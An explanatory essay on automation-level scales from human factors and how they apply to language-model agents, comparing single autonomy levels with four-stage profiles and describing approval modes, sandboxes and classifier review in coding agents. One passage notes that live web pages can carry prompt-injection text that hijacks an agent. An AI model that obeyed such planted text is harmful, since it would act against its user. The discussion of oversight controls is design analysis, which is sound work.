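# Stage-by-stage automation levels and the description of AI agent autonomy

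## Automation levels and language-model agents

A level of automation is a step on an ordered scale that runs from work done entirely by a person to work done entirely by a machine. Such scales come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers have used them since the 1970s to describe undersea robots, cockpits, air-traffic control rooms and, later, cars. People now need similar descriptions for language-model agents, in which a language model runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it reaches a goal. Anyone who gives an agent access to a company's files has to be able to tell colleagues how much it does alone. One way to describe this is to give the whole agent a single level. Another, also from human factors, is to split the work into stages and give each stage its own level.

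### What counts as automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) count a machine as automation if it does all or part of a function that a person used to do or conceivably could do. Because of the word "could", the definition includes a computer that recalculates the paths of forty aircraft every few seconds, even if no controller ever worked that way.

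Automation comes in degrees because a machine can take over only part of a task. An autopilot can hold an altitude while the pilot still chooses it. A more capable one might work out a better altitude and suggest it, or climb there and report afterwards. All of these fall between flying by hand and flying without a pilot, and calling them all "automated" leaves out most of what a pilot would want to know about them. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes a person's work as well as replacing some of it. A pilot using an autopilot steers less and monitors more, and monitoring is a different job that can go wrong in its own ways.

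### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale of automation levels comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles remotely from a ship or from shore. A teleoperator is a remotely controlled machine with sensors and usually a mechanical arm. Computers were just becoming small enough to take over some of the operator's work, and the two engineers needed a way to describe how a person and a computer could divide it. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were a reply to the tendency at the time to think of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank never meant the scale to tell designers which level to choose, though critics later objected that it gave no such guidance.

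Their original table ran to three pages. Later writers usually print a condensed version with one line per level, roughly like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
| :--- | :--- |
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
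| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Suppose two airliners at the same altitude are on converging paths, and a controller has a few minutes to separate them. At level 2, the computer lists the manoeuvres that would work (a climb, a descent or a turn, for either aircraft), and the controller picks one and radios it to the pilot. At level 4, the computer recommends a single manoeuvre, such as a right turn for the northbound aircraft. The controller can ignore the advice, and if she accepts it, she still has to give the instruction herself.

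At level 6 the computer prepares the instruction, starts a countdown, and transmits it unless the controller vetoes it in time. This is a bigger change than moving up one level might seem, because from level 6 on the manoeuvre goes ahead if the controller is busy with something else and does nothing, whereas up to level 5 it does not.

At level 7, the computer sends the instruction and immediately tells the controller, so she can correct a turn only after it has begun. At level 10, the computer chooses and sends the instruction without regard to her, and she may find out only when she sees a dot on the screen change direction.

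Human-factors researchers worry that higher levels of automation can weaken situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what a system and its surroundings are doing and will do next. The controller at level 2 has to keep track of the surrounding traffic to compare manoeuvres, but at level 7 she may not be following it. If the computer then fails, she has to work out what the traffic is doing before she can separate aircraft by hand, possibly with very little time. Experiments are needed to establish how often this happens and at which levels.

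The ten rows cover only part of the controller's job, though. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, levels 5 and 6 in who releases the action, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person hears afterwards. No row covers how anyone learned that the two aircraft were converging. Two control rooms can therefore both be at level 4 even though one has automated far more of the work. In the first, the controller watches the radar, spots the problem herself and asks the computer for advice. In the second, the computer tracks every aircraft, predicts the conflict ten minutes ahead and puts a warning next to its recommendation. Parasuraman and colleagues, who reprinted the condensed version, accordingly presented it as a scale for selecting decisions and actions.

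### The loop of a language-model agent

The gap matters for agents because much of their work is finding things out. For example, a developer might type one sentence asking a coding agent to fix a bug in a repository, the folder that holds a software project's code and change history. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a typical run. The agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see which fail, edits the code and runs the tests again. It then fixes a complaint from the linter (a program that checks code for style and simple errors), runs the tests once more and saves the result.

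*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, opens files and runs tests for it. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the developer or a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a particular command. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model then produces its next response using that output, such as the contents of a file or a list of failing tests. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

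The agent's last message might be a report that the bug is fixed, or it might be a question. It is not necessarily the main product of the run, since the agent may already have rewritten files on the developer's machine. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

### Where a person can step in

Most human control over agents is exercised between the model's request for a command and the harness's execution of it. The harness can run the command, refuse it, or ask the user for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes two settings for Codex. The sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when Codex has to ask first. In the standard preset, Codex reads files, makes edits and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but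 needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

In the example of the developer with the bug, control depends mainly on what the agent may read, whether anyone reviews its plan, and which commands need approval.

Agents usually have the most freedom when reading. In Manual, the strictest everyday permission mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reading is the only thing the agent can do without asking for permission, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. But a setting in Claude Code makes the agent ask before it reads outside its working folders, and OpenAI's Codex by default takes web search results from a stored index instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI's reason is that a live page can contain text written to hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Limits on reading therefore protect against hijacking as well as leaked secrets, because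 what an agent reads can change what it does next.

The plan is the second point. In plan mode, Anthropic's Claude Code explores the repository and writes up its proposed changes, and in most sessions the harness blocks edits to the code until the developer approves. When she accepts the plan, she also chooses whether to check each edit herself or let the edits run under automatic checks. She can instead send the agent back to keep planning.

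The settings vary most at the third point, commands. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and uses of the network. A looser mode allows edits and common file operations without approval but still requires it for most other commands. In auto mode, nearly everything runs without a prompt, and a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in current versions. The least restrictive mode skips almost all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated machines.

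People seem to treat plans and commands differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. These figures come from a company explaining why it wants fewer prompts, and it acknowledges that most prompts concern safe, routine commands, which people should approve. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a better draft. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that "a person approves it" describes two different kinds of control, depending on whether the person is approving a decision or one of the many small actions that carry it out.

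### A working scale, and the question

Ten levels are more than most of these settings need. Three will do for the examples, on what can be called the working scale:

- **0**: the person does it.
- **1**: the agent proposes it, or needs the person's approval.
- **2**: the agent does it without asking.

Level 1 on the working scale covers Sheridan and Verplank's levels 2 to 5, and level 2 covers their levels 6 and above. Their level 6 is a borderline case because a person can veto the action, but it belongs in level 2 because the machine acts unless someone stops it. "Asking" means asking a person, so when a classifier reviews a command and no human sees it, the level is 2, however good the classifier is.

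An agent that never asks for approval can be at level 0 for editing rather than level 2. OpenAI lists a combination of settings in which Codex can only read files and never requests approval to do anything else, so the developer has to edit the code herself.

Parasuraman and colleagues divide a system's work into four stages that a designer can automate separately: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. A stage profile lists the automation level of each stage in that order. For example, the profile 2-2-1-0 describes a system that gathers and analyses information unprompted, proposes a decision and leaves a person to carry it out.

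Two developers might set up the bug fix differently. One lets the agent read the entire repository and work out the cause, but approves every edit and command. The other picks out two files, tells the agent what is wrong with them, and lets it edit and test without approval. Rating each agent with a single level requires a judgment about which is more autonomous, and whatever the judgment, a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which arrangement is in place. A profile of four levels can distinguish them, but it is harder to learn to read. The working scale has only three values, while there are 81 possible profiles (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), most of which will be unfamiliar. The question is whether a profile preserves enough additional information about an agent to justify the effort of reading three more numbers.

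## The case for a separate level at each stage

The idea of rating each stage separately came from air-traffic control. In the 1990s a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had to recommend how much of a controller's work to automate. The panel had used the ten-level scale in an earlier report. In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), it concluded that the scale best suited the selection of decisions and actions, and it added two more scales for the rest of the work.

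The new scale for information rated a system by how many of six things it could do with raw data. The six were filtering out irrelevant aircraft, sending different information to different people, combining measurements into something more useful, attaching a confidence estimate to its output, checking sensors against each other, and accepting requests in ordinary language. A system that did all six well had the highest level. The new scale for carrying out an action had two values, manual and automated.

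Wickens and Parasuraman, two of the report's editors, then worked with Sheridan to turn the three scales into four stages. They split information into acquisition and analysis, and they let the automation of action vary by degrees instead of being on or off. Parasuraman and colleagues published the result in May 2000 in *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*. Wickens later revisited the idea's origins in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). The twenty years in the title go back to about the time of the panel's report, a little before the paper that people usually cite.

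The four stages follow a simplified picture of how people process information: they notice things, work out what is going on, decide, and respond. The paper acknowledges that the stages overlap in practice. Its division is meant to help designers, and it does not claim to have settled how the mind works.

### The four stages

Information acquisition means sensing and registering raw data. At a low level of automation, a radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern and displays everything it detects, so the controller has to pick out the aircraft that matter. At a high level, software filters the picture and shows her only the aircraft it has selected. Highlighting falls between the two. If the software highlights the wrong aircraft, she may still notice the right one because it remains on the screen, which she couldn't do if the software had filtered it out.

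Information analysis covers the inferences made before anyone chooses what to do. A fairly simple tool predicts a trend. It draws each aircraft's path a few minutes ahead, and the controller compares the paths to judge whether two aircraft will come too close. A more automated tool combines several measurements into one value. The National Research Council gives the example of a computer that takes the position, heading and speed of two aircraft, calculates how long they have until they meet, and converts that time into a priority score. The controller then has much less geometry to work out in her head, but she also has less to check, because a wrong score looks much like a right one.

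At the decision selection stage, the machine helps to choose among possible actions or makes the choice itself. Parasuraman and colleagues compare two systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground. A ground proximity warning system suggests a single manoeuvre, pulling up, and the pilot can ignore it, which puts it at level 4 on the ten-level scale. A proposed system for combat aircraft would take over the controls if the pilot failed to react, which puts it at level 7. The two systems could detect the same mountain at the same moment with identical sensors, but only the second would pull the aircraft up if the pilot did nothing.

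Action implementation means carrying out a choice, and automating it replaces a person's hand or voice. Suppose a pilot receives a new flight plan from the ground. With little automation, she types it into the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. With more, she loads the whole plan with a single keypress. Her decision to accept the plan may be the same in both cases, but typing it in makes her read every point on the route at least once, which she may not do if she only presses a key. The National Research Council panel worried enough about this to recommend that messages affecting control of an aircraft should load only when a pilot actively chooses to load them.

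A system can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another, which is the main reason to rate the stages separately. The two control rooms that both came out at level 4 now have different profiles on the working scale. The room where the controller spots the conflict herself is 0-0-1-0, and the room where the computer warns the controller of it is 2-2-1-0. Both controllers choose the manoeuvre and speak the instruction. If the computers fail, though, the controller in the 2-2-1-0 room loses the conflict warnings as well as the advice.

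### How a designer chooses the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the model to guide the design of automation as well as describe it. In their procedure, a designer chooses a stage to automate and a provisional level for it, then asks how that level would affect the person's performance. If the answer is acceptable, she asks how reliable the automation is and what consequences its errors would have. If any answer is unacceptable, she changes the level and starts again.

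A designer building a tool to separate converging aircraft might begin with decision selection and provisionally pick level 7, at which the computer acts first and informs the controller afterwards. She would then have to consider how this level affects the controller's mental workload and situation awareness, and whether it leads to complacency or loss of skill.

In this case, the controller's workload will probably fall somewhat, because the controller has fewer conflicts to solve. However, a tool that is awkward to set up or needs constant correction can add more work than it removes.

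Situation awareness is more of a problem. People keep better track of what they have done than of what is done around them. Wickens, in his part of *Human-Automation Interaction Research* by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), connects this with the generation effect, in which people remember actions less well when they did not come up with them. A controller who chose to turn the northbound aircraft is likely to remember turning it. If the computer turned it and put a line of text on her screen, she may have to look again to find out where it is heading.

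In this literature, complacency means relying on automation so much that one stops checking it. It is a particular danger with reliable automation, because frequent errors keep users alert. Someone whose tool is wrong only twice a year may stop checking it and miss one of those errors.

Skills fade without use, so a controller who has not separated aircraft by hand for a year will be slower at it. The National Research Council panel pointed out that automation can also make taking over harder by letting more aircraft into the same airspace, which leaves the controller with more traffic to sort out and weaker skills for doing it. The panel thought that the safety consequences of a failure depended on the difference between the time available and the time people need to recover. It recommended designing systems so that recovery does not rely on skills that are likely to fade.

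Level 7 therefore does well on workload and probably badly on the other three. The designer then considers level 4, where the system offers a single suggestion. She checks the same four effects, finds them more acceptable, and goes on to assess reliability.

The National Research Council panel warned against trusting a single reliability figure, such as a 99.7% chance that the system works. Such figures are estimates of an average, often with very wide uncertainty, and they leave out any failure the analyst didn't imagine. The panel's example is a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach-control centre with a backhoe. Analysts also find it extremely hard to estimate how often software and people will fail, and an air-traffic system contains a lot of both. The panel still found reliability analysis useful for discovering which failures would matter most.

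A decision aid can also give bad advice that looks correct. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) describes an aid that recommends a climb to get an aircraft out of a conflict with a second aircraft, but the climb puts it in conflict with a third. The advice resolves the conflict in the warning, so the controller can catch the mistake only if she knows about the third aircraft.

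The consequences of an error also vary a great deal within one job. When a computer hands an aircraft over from one controller to the next, the result is predictable and the risk fairly low. When a computer sends an instruction to an aircraft, the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The National Research Council panel used these two cases to argue that designers should keep decision automation lower where the outcome is less certain. A tool that does both tasks could reasonably have a high decision level for handovers and a low one for instructions. It would then need two profiles, because the levels describe how each task is automated rather than the tool as a whole.

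A high level of automation can still be appropriate when an error could do great harm. When a nuclear reactor develops certain serious faults, its control rods drop automatically to shut it down. Parasuraman and colleagues accept this because no operator could reliably respond in time. Requiring an operator's approval would only delay the shutdown.

After choosing a level for decisions, the designer repeats the exercise for the other stages. She may then have to revisit a level she has already set. For example, if she raises the automation level for analysis so that the controller sees only a priority score, the controller may no longer know enough to judge a suggested manoeuvre, and she needs to reconsider a decision level that had looked safe.

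### Ceilings

This procedure sets the highest level of automation a designer should use at each stage, but she may choose a lower one. If level 4 passes every test, she may still build a tool at level 2 because her controllers prefer to see several options, or leave the task manual because nobody has trouble with it. The National Research Council panel said that the availability of a technology is no reason to automate.

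Apart from workload, the effects on people that the designer considers are mostly harms that tend to grow as the machine takes over more. The designer can use them to show that a level is too high, but needs separate evidence about delays, errors or overworked staff to show that a team needs the automation in the first place.

Ceilings also make a profile harder to interpret. Suppose a manager writes 2-2-1-1 next to the name of a system. If this describes the system in use, each stage has exactly the level shown. If it is a ceiling, the system could have any of 36 profiles (3 × 3 × 2 × 2), including 0-0-0-0, where a person does everything. Anyone who publishes a profile therefore has to state which kind it is.

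### Linking decisions to actions

Parasuraman and colleagues use future air-traffic control as an example. They recommend high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, if the system proves reliable. They also accept high levels for making decisions when the risk is low, but in risky situations they recommend that the computer do no more than suggest one option.

The National Research Council panel had set the same limit two years earlier. It allowed designers to exceed the limit only if they prevented the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and provided a way of recovering from failures.

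If a designer exceeds the limit anyway, the 2000 paper recommends keeping action implementation at a moderate level. A person then has to act before the decision takes effect, and has a last chance to catch an error.

In the earlier example, the aid sends a climbing aircraft into a second conflict. If the computer both chooses the climb and transmits it, the aircraft is already climbing by the time the controller learns of the climb. If she has to radio the instruction herself, she says the aircraft's call sign and new altitude aloud, and she may remember that another aircraft is at that altitude. This gives her a chance to catch the error, but she may still miss it through complacency, reading out the hundredth instruction without thinking because the previous ninety-nine were fine.

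The panel's version of the rule applies sooner. It advised controllers to carry out an action by hand or voice when the computer narrows the choice to a few options, and especially when it suggests only one. The panel reasoned that speaking an instruction encourages a controller to review it. But its scales allowed manual action only up to level 4 for decisions. Above that level the machine acted by definition, so the panel could not describe a system that decides and then waits for a person to act. Making action a full stage with its own levels made it possible to describe such a system.

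On the working scale, the main combinations for a risky task look like this:

| Decision | Action | What happens | The recommendation for risky tasks |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | 0 | The computer suggests a climb; the controller accepts it and speaks the instruction | Within the decision ceiling, and what the panel preferred |
| 1 | 2 | The computer suggests a climb; once the controller accepts it, the computer transmits it | Within the decision ceiling, but the panel advised against it |
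| 2 | 1 | The computer settles on a climb; the controller has to release the instruction | Above the decision ceiling, with the recommended safeguard |
| 2 | 2 | The computer settles on a climb and transmits it | Above the decision ceiling, without the safeguard |

The difference between a 1 for decisions and a 1 for actions is smaller than it looks in the table. A controller who can refuse to release an instruction can in effect veto the decision behind it, but she has no part in making that decision. In the third row, nobody has asked her whether a climb is the best manoeuvre, and she may not have seen any alternatives. She is there to stop plainly wrong instructions and will probably let a merely poor one through.

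Suppose an organisation wants to write the safeguard into its rules as a single level. The closest rule on the ten-level scale is "go no higher than level 5", the last level at which nothing happens until a person approves. This is a decent rule and easier to remember than the table. But it makes no distinction between a controller who speaks every instruction and one who accepts each suggestion with a keypress, and the panel had a reason for separating the two.

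Adding the levels of the four stages into a total does worse. A system with the profile 0-0-2-2 leaves a person to find the conflict, then chooses and transmits the manoeuvre by itself. Its total is 4. A system with the profile 2-2-1-1 does all the watching and predicting but needs a person for both the decision and the action. Its total is 6, even though it has the safeguard that the first system lacks. Any cap on the total that excludes the first system therefore also excludes the second.

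A more careful opponent could add up just the decision and action levels and cap that sum at 3, which would exclude only the combination of 2 and 2. However, someone has to rate the two stages separately before adding them, so the sum saves the rater no effort. A reader also cannot tell from a sum of 3 whether the controller chooses and the computer transmits or the computer chooses and the controller transmits, and these jobs need different training.

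The recommendation makes the permitted level of one stage depend on the level of another, so anyone checking a system against it has to know both. This is probably the best argument for stage profiles, because it rests on a specific need rather than a general feeling that more detail is better. However, it justifies separate levels only for decision and action, the two stages the recommendation uses. Including levels for acquisition and analysis needs a different justification, such as showing how much a person will have to reconstruct if the system fails.

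### What the model leaves open

Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that they have a proper scale of levels only for decisions, and that for the other three stages they give examples of lower and higher automation without defining the steps in between.

Two people can give the same equipment different profiles without either making a mistake, unless they first agree on what the job is. For example, a plain radar picture is at level 0 on the working scale if the job is picking out the aircraft that matter, because the controller does all of it. The level is 2 if the job is detecting aircraft in the first place, since the radar does that alone. Both ratings are sensible, and the definition of information acquisition doesn't settle which is right.

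The National Research Council panel's list of six features partly solves the problem for information, because a reader can check which features a system has. But some features are matters of degree, and a filter and a confidence estimate may not be worth the same. The panel called its levels qualitative and relative and said it did not intend them as ordinal scales, on which each step is strictly higher than the one before. The digits in a profile therefore need careful interpretation, since a 2 for acquisition and a 2 for action do not represent equal amounts of automation.

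The other gap is that the procedure has a designer consider workload, awareness, complacency, skill, reliability and cost, but gives no weights for trading them off. Suppose a new tool cuts a controller's workload by a third but makes her ten seconds slower to notice a failure. A designer in an understaffed centre might accept this and one whose controllers have time to spare might reject it, yet both would have followed the procedure correctly.

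The abstract of the 2000 paper describes the model as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. That seems too strong. Researchers can measure workload and response times objectively, and the procedure makes it harder for a designer to forget one of them, but the designer must still judge how much of one to give up for another. A stage profile records the outcome of that judgment, but readers also need the reasons to evaluate it.

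### Wickens's defence

The model had become standard by 2017, when David Kaber, a human-factors researcher at North Carolina State University, questioned models of types and levels of automation in the lead article of a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue addressed concerns that research methods were lagging behind the makers of cars, trucks and drones.

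Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed with Kaber. Their reply summarised his argument that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that how people and automation interact probably depends on more than information processing. They also agreed that researchers should spend less time on artificial laboratory tasks and more on the problems that designers of real systems face.

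Wickens replied in defence of the model. By then he had built a further theory on the stages, the trade-off model, which holds that as a system's degree of automation rises, people do better while the automation works and worse when it fails. A higher degree of automation means a higher level, a later stage, or both. He argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design by simplifying the trade-off model in places and elaborating it in others. In his part of Hancock and colleagues, he had already called the model elegant but perhaps too simple.

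For most of his NASA talk, Wickens simplifies the four stages to two: situation assessment ("what's going on") and decision and action ("what do we do?"). His example is an aid that helps pilots avoid other aircraft. At a low level of situation assessment, the aid displays all nearby traffic, and at a high level it displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. At a low level of decision support, it offers "climb or turn left", and at a high level it makes the decision and sometimes carries it out.

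This version is much easier to learn. But it merges decision with action, and the safeguard for risky decisions depends on keeping them separate. Wickens can compare the broad effects of early and late automation without that distinction, but a designer needs it to decide whether the computer may transmit the climb instruction.

The talk also adds transparency, which no profile includes. Wickens uses the term to mean showing people what the automation is doing and why, or giving them a clear view of the data it works from. In one of his examples, a controller sees the usual map of the traffic from above, and a second display adds the altitudes from the side, which lets her see that a suggested climb leads towards another aircraft. Adding this display doesn't change the computer's level at any stage, so two systems with identical profiles can differ greatly in how easily a controller can tell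 that the advice is wrong.

Wickens combines stage and level into a single ranking that he calls degree of automation. For many pairs of systems the ranking is clear. An aid that decides on a climb ranks above one that offers two options, because it has a higher level at the same stage. But the display that hides all traffic but one aircraft has a high level at an early stage, and the aid that offers "climb or turn left" has a low level at a late one. His definition does not settle which of these is more automated. In his simplest graphs he puts decision support above situation assessment and leaves out the level of each, so the aid counts as more automated than the display.

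## The case for a single level

A single level avoids the problem of ranking the display against the aid, because the rater gives each system one number instead of splitting its work into stages. A higher number means more autonomy. The number may be badly chosen, but people can use it in ways that would be awkward with a profile.

Suppose a company runs thirty agents. If each has a single level, a manager can sort the list, remember roughly where the agents she uses stand, and notice when an update moves one from 2 to 4. She can also write a rule such as "no agent above level 3 may open customer records", which a new employee can apply on his first day. The same rule written in profiles would need a limit for each stage, and people would find it harder to picture what it allows. A ceiling of 2-2-1-1 permits 36 profiles, whereas a ceiling of level 3 on a five-level scale permits three levels.

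A plain label might also help the person using the agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and test agents, describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over. Some also hesitated to type a prompt because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go. A label such as "level 4: you approve" would at least make their role clear. The study found the confusion, but the label is only a possible remedy.

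Many agent scales copy the one for cars. The J3016 standard of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) divides driving automation into six levels, from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car drives itself. Pickaxe, a software vendor, recommends it as a model for agents, and Conffab's *The 5 levels of AI agent autonomy* (2025) sets an agent scale beside the six driving levels. The investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners says the self-driving car industry inspired its own scale. A single level is useful because other rules can refer to it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that a level 2 vehicle needs less rigorous validation than a level 4 one, and that people who deploy agents have no shared vocabulary of this kind. But a car has only one job, so its level is easier to define than that of an agent that both books flights and edits code.

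### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang designed a scale specifically for agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, so they name each level after the role that remains for the user. In their running example, a user shares a computer with an agent and asks it to help her understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

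| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | Operator | She plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when she asks. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. They divide the tasks, and she can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and consults her about which topics to pursue. She can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
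| 4 | Approver | The agent displays its plan without asking for comments. It contacts her only when it is stuck, for instance at a login screen, or needs her to sign off on a consequential action. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. She can read its activity log and switch it off, but nothing else. |

The line between levels 3 and 4 is easy to miss. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with the format of the final report. At level 3, the agent might ask the user what she wants from the report. At level 4, it picks a casual document with bullet points and asks her to confirm. She answers a question in both cases, but at level 4 the agent has already made the choice, and a busy user will probably say yes. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4.

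The model, tools, computer and request are the same at all five levels. This supports Feng and colleagues' main argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Without that separation, a single level would tend to become a score for how good the agent is, and a developer would have little reason to choose a low one.

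They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean roughly what an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it works through calculations in the background all day without supervision. The level alone is therefore a poor guide to danger. A level 5 agent with only a calculator can do less harm than a level 3 agent with access to the company's bank account, so the manager's rule has to specify what the agent can reach (in her case, customer records) as well as its level.

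This scale includes information that a stage profile leaves out. One difference between levels 2 and 3 is whether the user can take over the agent's work and edit its output directly. The stage profile could be the same at both levels, because the agent could gather information, analyse it, decide and act to the same extent. Someone who needs to know what a user can do during a run may therefore learn more from the user's role than from four stage levels.

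The role "approver" also leaves out detail, since it covers both a user who only supplies a password when the agent reaches a login screen and one who signs off on every purchase. Someone deciding whether to let the agent spend money would want to know which kind of approver they would be.

### Certifying a level

If a company relies on levels, somebody has to check them. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body would issue it, and they suggest the UK government's AI Security Institute or METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

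To get a certificate, the developer gives this body a working copy of the agent and an autonomy case, an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body then runs private tests. If the agent's behaviour matches the case, the body issues the certificate. If not, it asks the developer to revise the agent, the case or both. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, because it can change when the agent needs to involve the user. The developer then has to apply again, though Feng and colleagues expect a minor change to go through faster.

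Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents to this one. A group of only level 1 agents would be useless, since every agent would be waiting for instructions. A group of level 5 agents might barely communicate, which would make it hard to steer or debug. An examiner could certify a stage profile instead, but she would have to test four limits rather than one, and everyone who relied on the certificate would have to understand all four.

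The weak point is the test that Feng and colleagues sketch for assigning a level, an "assisted evaluation" in which an agent attempts a set of tasks with a user standing by. In the first round the user gives no help, and if the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the user gives the approvals and rejections typical of level 4 in the next round, then adds the help typical of level 3, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level is the one that matches the user's involvement in that final round.

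This makes the level depend partly on capability. Suppose two agents never consult anyone, but one usually gets the tasks right and the other usually gets them wrong. The first passes at level 5. The second fails that round and may end up at a lower level once a user helps it, even though its developer designed it to be just as independent. If a certificate sets a ceiling, the examiner needs to know whether the agent stops and asks when it should, and a success rate measures this only indirectly. This is a flaw in an early proposal for measuring levels, and examiners could instead test for this behavior directly.

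Agents one level apart can also pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues consider the risks similar for a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. A safety rule that started at level 5 would cover only the first agent.

### Levels in the AI Agent Index

The scale has already had a fairly large trial. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used it in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* to describe 30 prominent agents. They worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not run experiments. According to the index's *Further Details*, the entries describe the agents as they were on 31 December 2025. A second annotator reviewed every entry.

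Giving each system a single level made some useful comparisons possible. Staufer and colleagues used a minimum of level 2 as a simple first filter for 95 candidates. They could summarise whole product categories, putting chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 to 5. Business agents were at levels 1 to 2 while a customer was designing them, and often at 3 to 5 once they were running. A single level also makes findings simple enough for a policymaker to repeat in a meeting. According to the AI Agent Index website, for example, 13 agents have "frontier levels of autonomy", and the developers of only four of them disclose any safety evaluations of the agent itself.

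But most individual products received a range instead of one level, and the ranges have different causes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user, is at levels 2 to 4, and all three levels can occur during one task. According to its entry in the AI Agent Index, the user can take over and hand control back (level 2), the agent can ask for feedback (level 3), and in some cases the agent carries on if the user doesn't reply (level 4).

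The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry lists levels 1 to 4 because the product has several modes. The annotator compares plan mode to a simple chatbot, while with automatic approval the agent can take many steps without asking. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build agents for jobs such as sales, is rated at levels 1 to 3 during design and level 5 when events trigger the finished agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, is rated at levels 4 to 5 because the annotator couldn't tell which was right. According to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, the annotator had not seen the agent ask for approval.

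The dash in "4–5" for Comet has a different meaning from the dash in "2–4" for ChatGPT Agent, though a reader would probably assume they mean the same thing. An afternoon of testing might narrow Comet's range to a single level, but ChatGPT Agent's range would remain.

The category summaries also leave out exceptions. Staufer and colleagues classify both ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code as chat products, but each reaches level 4, outside the stated range for chat assistants. Some ratings are debatable too. At level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user does the planning, but in Claude Code's plan mode the agent explores the repository and writes the plan, which looks more like level 2 or 3.

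Defenders of a single level can answer most of this by rating settings rather than products. The resulting labels are still short, such as "Claude Code with automatic approval, level 4" or "Breeze, running in the background, level 5". Stage profiles also have to be assigned to each setting, since a change of mode can alter a profile as easily as a level. When a rule only needs to limit autonomy, the highest level a product reaches is enough. A company that bans everything above level 3 can reject ChatGPT Agent without working out how often it operates at level 2.

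### When four levels can become one

Someone who already has stage profiles may still want one number per agent, for sorting and for writing rules. Whether she can get one depends on which profiles she has to compare. Wickens and his colleagues, who rank systems by degree of automation, rely on three postulates, each of which assumes that the systems are otherwise alike:

- A higher level at the same stage counts as more automation, so 2-0-0-0 ranks above 1-0-0-0.
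- The same level at a later stage counts as more automation, so 0-0-1-0 ranks above 1-0-0-0.
- As a consequence, higher levels at a greater number of stages count as more automation, so 2-2-1-0 ranks above 1-1-0-0.

Wickens and his colleagues illustrate the postulates with three cases, then add a fourth that has no ranking. In Case 4, one system has a higher level at an earlier stage and the other has a lower level at a later stage. The display that hides all traffic but one aircraft and the aid that offers "climb or turn left" are such a pair. Ranking them requires knowing how many steps at one stage equal one step at another, which an ordered scale doesn't show. Wickens and his colleagues have no confidence that anyone can measure it.

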